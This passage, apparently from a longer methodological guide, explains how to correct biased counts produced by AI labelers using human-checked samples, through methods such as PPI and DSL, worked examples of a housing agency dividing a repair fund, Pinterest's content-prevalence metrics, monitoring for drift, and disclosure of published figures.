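The last comparison makes the corrections look worse than they are. An uncorrected analysis detects more real effects partly because its intervals are too narrow, which also leads it to report many effects that do not exist. A correction that widens the intervals will therefore detect fewer real effects and report fewer false ones.

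On average, 1,000 human labels alone did better than any method that used AI labels, reducing the overall risk to about 20%. In contrast, the corrected estimates of Ludwig and colleagues always had a smaller average squared error than estimates from human labels alone, and Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues also found that DSL did better on average.

Dataset size probably explains part of this conflict. Baumann and colleagues capped their datasets at about 10,000 texts, so a sample of 1,000 human labels left at most nine unchecked texts for each checked one. Ludwig and colleagues had 19 unchecked texts for each checked one. In Chen and colleagues' simulations on power analysis, getting most of the benefit of AI labels took 10 to 20 AI-labeled items per checked one. The studies also measured different things, and a more precise estimate does not always change whether a result is significant.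 The housing agency has 99 unchecked reports for each checked one, so the finding that human labels alone do best may not apply to it.

### How many labels a correction needs

Advice on the minimum number of human labels varies too. *Bias Correction Requires 600–1000 Ground Truth Samples*, a short summary of tests of DSL and a similar method, reports that corrections reliably beat uncorrected estimates only with at least 600 to 1,000 labels. With 200 to 400, they could increase the error. This seems to contradict the good results with 125 labels in the Congress data.

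The answer depends on how biased the uncorrected estimate is. Correction removes bias but adds sampling error, so it reduces the typical error only if the bias was larger than the sampling error it adds. For a share, when AI labels are plentiful, the break-even point is roughly:

checks needed = variance of the corrected estimate per check ÷ bias²

With PPI++, this variance is about 0.02 in the housing example. The uncorrected city-wide share is 2.48 percentage points too high, so the corrected share becomes as accurate as the uncorrected one at about 33 checks. If the bias were only 0.5 points, that would take about 800 checks.

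An agency cannot use this formula to skip the checks, because only the checks reveal the bias. A smaller typical error also does not make an uncorrected interval valid. In the same summary, corrected standard errors were 4 to 10 times as large when human labels were few, but coverage rose from about 77% to about 95%. The wider interval is more useful for a decision that depends on the margin of error.

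### Choosing a method

The choice depends mainly on how the agency drew its human-checked sample and what it wants to estimate.

| Method | Best suited to | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | Small collections, or AI labels that correlate weakly with human ones | Wide intervals |
| Error-rate correction | Error rates measured on a different mix of items, or reused over time | Wrong if the rates have changed or differ between groups; unstable for rare categories |
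| PPI, with a tuned weight | Shares and simple comparisons from a random sample | Little gain for rare categories; needs a separate correction for each group |
| DSL | Planned regressions, especially with unequal sampling probabilities or a mislabeled explanatory variable | Can be unstable with fewer than about 200 checks or very small sampling probabilities |

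## Making the decision and keeping the measurement honest

Correction removes the bias from the housing agency's figures but leaves a margin of error, and the agency still has to divide its 10 million. It also has to keep the figures reliable in later years, when the reports and the AI coder may have changed.

### How uncertain the split is

Suppose people check 1,000 random reports in each district. The table shows the typical result for district B, whose correct share of the fund is 75%.

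| Basis for the split | District B's share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected AI labels | 63.4% | 62% to 65% |
| Human labels alone | 75% | 66% to 84% |
| PPI++ (human labels adjusted with AI labels) | 75% | 68% to 82% |

The uncorrected interval is the narrowest, but it excludes the right answer. The correction removes a loss of 1.16 million for district B that the uncorrected interval doesn't show, and leaves a known uncertainty of about 0.7 million either way. The corrected split is off by about 300,000 on average, and it would be further off than the uncorrected split in only about one sample in 500.

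The agency should compute this interval for the split itself. The corrected hazard shares have intervals of about 1.3% to 2.7% in A and 5.0% to 7.0% in B. Combining the extremes would give B anywhere from 65% to 84% of the fund. This range is too wide because both estimates are rarely so far off at once. A bootstrap avoids this problem if it redraws the checked reports within each district and recomputes the split each time.

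### When the interval straddles a choice

If overpaying A does as much harm as overpaying B by the same amount, the agency can divide the fund according to its best estimate. If it wants to avoid payments it may regret, it can hold some money back. Every split inside the interval gives B at least 6.8 million and A at least 1.8 million, so the agency could pay those amounts now and keep 1.4 million in reserve. Raising the number of checks to 4,000 per district would roughly halve the interval, so the agency could then pay out about half of the reserve.

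Cut-offs are harder because a small error can reverse the decision. Suppose the cut-off for sending an emergency team is again 5%, and a third district has a corrected share of 5.5%, with an interval from 4.5% to 6.5%. Narrowing the margin to half a point would take about 3,600 checks. Those checks would be wasted in district A, whose interval is far from the cut-off.

The city could also treat 4.5% to 6.5% as a buffer zone in which an inspector visits before anyone decides. Or it could weigh the two possible mistakes by their cost:

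send a team if the probability that the share exceeds 5% is above: cost of a needless team ÷ (cost of a needless team + cost of a missed district)

If a needless team costs 50,000 and leaving out a district that needs one costs 200,000, the city would send a team whenever the probability that a district needs one is above 20%. With 1,000 checks, that means any district with a corrected share above about 4.6%. This calculation treats the margin of error as a probability distribution for the true share, which is reasonable when the city knows little else about the district.

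A rule for allocating money can magnify errors in the estimates it uses. The National Academies' *Using Estimates in Allocation Formulas*, a chapter from 2000 on US federal aid, examines simulations of areas whose poverty rates come from surveys. When eligibility has a sharp cut-off, sampling error gives money to some ineligible areas and denies it to some eligible ones. The chapter suggests letting payments rise gradually with the poverty rate instead. If a district's payment rose steadily from nothing at a 4% poverty rate to the full amount at 6%, an error of half a percentage point would change the payment by at most a quarter of the full amount.

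A "hold-harmless" rule, which guarantees an area most of last year's money, can prolong the effect of an error in the area's favor. With an 80% guarantee, an area that received 130 because of an overestimate gets at least 104 the next year, even if an accurate estimate would give it 100. The simulations showed that such a guarantee works against poorer areas when the total budget is fixed. Three-year averages could cushion falls in funding about as well, though they also respond more slowly to real changes in need.

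These remedies were designed mainly for random error. An average of three uncorrected years would still put the city's hazard share at 6.48%, so an agency that uses AI labels should correct them before averaging.

### Money moved by statistical error

The clearest example of how much data errors can matter in a real funding formula does not involve AI. Title I, a US program, gives money to school districts according to Census Bureau estimates of how many poor children live there. After the bureau began adding random noise to some of its statistics to protect privacy, Ryan Steed and three colleagues simulated the effect of such noise on Title I funding. *Policy Impacts of Statistical Uncertainty and Privacy*, their 2022 paper, reports that the simulated noise caused far less misallocation than errors already in the data, and that those existing errors particularly disadvantaged marginalized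 groups.

The study estimated that existing data error caused $1.06 billion in lost entitlements, and that privacy noise raised the loss to $1.11 billion. In *Technical Comment on “Policy impacts of statistical uncertainty and privacy”* (2023), Cui, Gong and colleagues dispute how the study simulated the errors, which was in effect to draw possible true counts around each published estimate. An unusually high estimate is more likely to be too high than too low, so Cui and colleagues pull the estimates toward a common baseline. One way of doing this gives about the same loss, $1.06 billion, and another gives $2.39 billion. The estimated loss therefore varies by about a factor of two across the three methods, but privacy noise adds only 2% to 5% under each.

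In an interview for Nextgov's *Statistical Uncertainty Could be Problematic for Evidence-Based Policies, Study Finds* (2022), Steed's co-author Alessandro Acquisti warned against generalizing too far from the study. The study shows that a funding formula can turn ordinary errors in official statistics into large losses, but it does not show how much money errors by AI coders misdirect.

*Fairness and representation in satellite-based poverty maps* (Aiken, Rolf and Blumenstock, 2023) shows how machine-learning errors can send aid to the wrong regions, though its aid programs are simulated and its models predict wealth on a scale instead of assigning categories. For each of ten countries, the researchers trained a model on satellite images and survey data from three-quarters of the regions, then used it to pick the poorest fifth of the rest. Only 54% to 71% of the regions it picked were actually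 among the poorest fifth.

In eight countries, including India, Kenya and Mexico, rural areas received 1 to 5 percentage points less of the aid than they would have if it had been allocated using survey data. Like many predictions, the model's estimates were too close to the average, so poor rural regions looked richer than they were. In the United States and the Philippines, rural areas received 2 to 3 points too much. Wealth is less closely tied to urban life there, and the model probably failed to detect poverty in built-up areas.

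Aiken and colleagues tried two corrections. Adjusting the average predicted wealth separately for urban and rural regions often helped, but could worsen the bias in the United States and the Philippines because it addressed only the first problem. Setting a separate eligibility threshold for each group brought the urban and rural totals close to those from survey data. Both methods required knowing which regions were urban, and neither reliably helped when the team had to predict this from the same images.

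### A correct total does not identify the mistakes

Aid can be divided correctly between urban and rural areas and still go to the wrong villages. The housing agency has the same problem with individual buildings. Its corrected total implies that about 2,880 of the 6,480 flagged reports are false alarms, but doesn't show which ones.

If the agency sent repair crews to every flagged building, 44% of the visits would be needless and 400 hazardous buildings would get none. Someone has to read a building's report before the agency sends a crew there. Reading all the flagged reports would remove the false alarms, apart from the readers' own mistakes. Finding the missed hazards would take much more reading, because only one in every 234 unflagged reports contains one.

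The corrections for totals cannot replace this reading. According to Dobi and colleagues, the labels behind Pinterest's daily statistics never trigger action against a post or a user.

### How Pinterest measures rule-breaking content every day

Pinterest measures the share of views that go to rule-breaking content, so a post with a million views counts as much as a million posts with one view each. The company's procedure has four steps:

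1. Give each post a weight equal to its views times a risk score, plus a small allowance so that every post has some chance of selection. The score comes from the models that help enforce the rules, but it never serves as a label.
2. Draw posts at random in proportion to these weights, typically 10,000 to 100,000 a day for each policy.
3. Have a language model label the drawn posts, using the written policy.
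4. Divide each post's views by its chance of selection, and compute:

share of views = sum of (views ÷ chance of selection) for posts labeled as violating ÷ the same sum for all drawn posts

In production, using risk scores to select posts raised the fraction of violating posts in the sample 6- to 11-fold. In a simulation, it narrowed the interval by 46%. Raising the scores to the fourth power made the interval 2.9 times as wide as it was with unchanged scores, because a few posts with tiny selection probabilities dominated the result. An outdated risk model is less dangerous. When Dobi and colleagues made the scores much less informative, the interval widened by 63% but the estimate stayed unbiased.

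The weights correct for how Pinterest selects posts but don't correct the model's labeling errors. If 0.1% of views are of posts that break a rule, a false positive rate of 0.1% would nearly double the measured share. Before launching a metric, Pinterest compares the model's results with the majority votes of three human reviewers. After launch, people check a random subsample of the daily posts.

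### When to switch the correction on

Pinterest nevertheless reports uncorrected figures by default. It applies the Rogan–Gladen correction, which adjusts a share for measured error rates, when the estimated false positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured share. It also applies the correction when the gap between the model and human reviewers approaches the smallest change the metric can reliably detect, which in typical configurations is a weekly change of 5% to 6.5% of the average level.

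The housing coder would fail the first test by a wide margin, since its false positive rate of 3% is almost half of its measured share of 6.48%. But a coder can pass that test and still get the level wrong. For a rare category, a coder exactly at the limit would overcount by 11% if it missed no violations and undercount by 22% if it missed 30% of them. The second test is meant to catch these errors.

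The default is reasonable because correcting with a poorly measured false positive rate adds noise, and a constant bias does little harm to a metric used mainly to trigger alerts about changes. But it is hard to show that the error is small enough to ignore. If the measured share is 0.1%, the first test requires a false positive rate below 0.01%. To establish that with simple random checks, people would have to review about 30,000 harmless posts and find no false alarms. The default makes sense for an internal alarm, but a published level or a budget needs a corrected figure beside the uncorrected one.

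Pinterest is also suspicious of sudden rises, because labeling errors push the measured share of a rare category upward. When an alert fires, the team has the model relabel the same posts and sends experts the violating posts that most influence the estimate. If the experts confirm that the model is at fault, the team remeasures the model's error rates, applies the correction and recalculates the affected days. This procedure checks for false alarms, so it would not explain a fall caused by missed violations, which the daily human checks have to catch.

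### When the model or the content changes

Measured error rates go out of date. Suppose a new report template raises the housing coder's false positive rate from 0.03 to 0.05, while hazards stay at 4% of reports. The measured share rises to 8.4%, and correcting it with the old rates gives 6.2%. PPI with a fresh random sample would still be right on average, because it measures the error in the new reports.

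A new model can have the same effect. On one Pinterest policy, Gemini 3.1 Pro's sensitivity was 18 percentage points higher than Claude Opus 4.6's. If a switch raised sensitivity from 0.72 to 0.90, the number of violations found would rise by a quarter with no change in the content. Pinterest keeps the same model version when it can, tests every update against expert labels, and periodically relabels old content when policies or prompts change. The housing agency could label one month's reports with both the old and new models so readers can see how much of any jump comes from the switch.

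An agency that can't label a full sample every month can still check whether the coder is getting worse. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) adapts PPI to do this. The agency first measures the coder's normal error rate. In each later round, a second model labels many reports and people label a few. PPI combines the two sets of labels to estimate the coder's error rate, and the method averages this rate over all rounds so far. It raises an alarm when the lower limit for this average exceeds the upper limit for the normal rate by more than a chosen tolerance.

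The agency can set the chance of ever raising a false alarm to 5%, for example, however long it monitors and however the reports change. But the method averages over all rounds, so it can react slowly. With a tolerance of one percentage point, if the coder's error rate were 3% for a year and then doubled, the average would not cross 4% until the seventh month after the change. Starting a new average each year would help, provided the agency divides the 5% among the years. The agency should also monitor the coder's false positives and false negatives separately, because their balance can shift while the total error rate stays the same.

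### Checking until the answer is clear

Repeated checking can also lead the agency to a false conclusion if it stops as soon as a result looks decisive. Suppose it checks reports in up to ten equal batches, computes an ordinary 95% interval after each, and stops once the interval excludes the 5% cut-off. If the true share were exactly 5%, at least one interval would exclude it about 19% of the time.

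If the agency plans only one extra round, it can use a 97.5% interval each time. These intervals are about 14% wider than 95% intervals, and the chance that either one misses the true share is at most 5%. If the agency wants to keep checking with no fixed end, it needs a confidence sequence, which is a series of intervals with a 95% probability that all of them contain the true value.

Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026) published such a method in November, in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*. As each item arrives, the method uses the AI labels and earlier human labels to set the probability of a human check, which never falls below a fixed minimum. It then updates the interval using a betting game. For each possible value of the share, an imaginary gambler starts with 1 unit and bets that the value is wrong. If the value is right,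 the bets are fair, and the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. The interval keeps only the values against which the gambler has less than 20 units. Because the 5% limit covers the whole run, the agency can stop whenever it likes.

The guarantee holds however biased the AI labels are, and better labels only reduce the number of checks needed. In one test, Gao and colleagues estimated how often DeepSeek-V4-Pro's verdicts on pairs of chatbot answers matched human votes. Their method needed about 870 human labels to reach an interval 10 points wide, compared with about 1,100 for the next best method. In a simulation, sending people the items on which several AI models disagreed worked worse than choosing items at random. It was better to send them items whose human label was hard to predict.

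Being able to stop at any time makes the interval wider. With 10,000 simulated items and about a fifth of them checked, it was 5.4 points wide, compared with 3.4 for an interval computed only once at the end. The method also assumes that the human labels are correct and that the population does not change. It suits an agency deciding when to stop checking this year's reports, but if the reports drift from year to year, the agency needs the monitoring method or fresh samples.

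### What a published figure should disclose

Steed told Nextgov that using the Census Bureau's margins of error properly can take a lot of expertise. An agency should therefore publish the interval for the number that drives the decision, along with what others need to check it:

- the target quantity, the codebook, and any filter that removed items before labeling
- the exact model version, the prompt, and the dates of labeling
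- how the agency drew the human-checked sample, with the sampling probabilities and the number checked in each group
- who set the reference labels, whether they saw the AI labels first, and how often they disagreed
- the counts of hits, misses, false alarms and correctly passed items in each group
- the uncorrected estimate, the estimate from human labels alone, and the corrected estimate with its interval and method
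- the results with other reasonable models and prompts
- any change in the model, prompt, codebook or source material since the last release, and whether the agency recalculated earlier figures
- the uses the figure does not support, such as decisions about single buildings

For district B, the central entry might read: "Serious hazards appear in 6.0% of reports (95% interval 5.0% to 7.0%). The uncorrected AI figure is 8.2%. People checked 1,000 randomly chosen reports without seeing the AI labels and found serious hazards in 60. The AI had flagged 54 of those 60 and 28 of the other 940."

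Pinterest publishes its method but withholds the levels for sensitive policies and the model's quality on each policy. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the false positive rate is small compared with the share being measured. A public agency dividing a repair fund should publish both the levels it measures and its model's quality.
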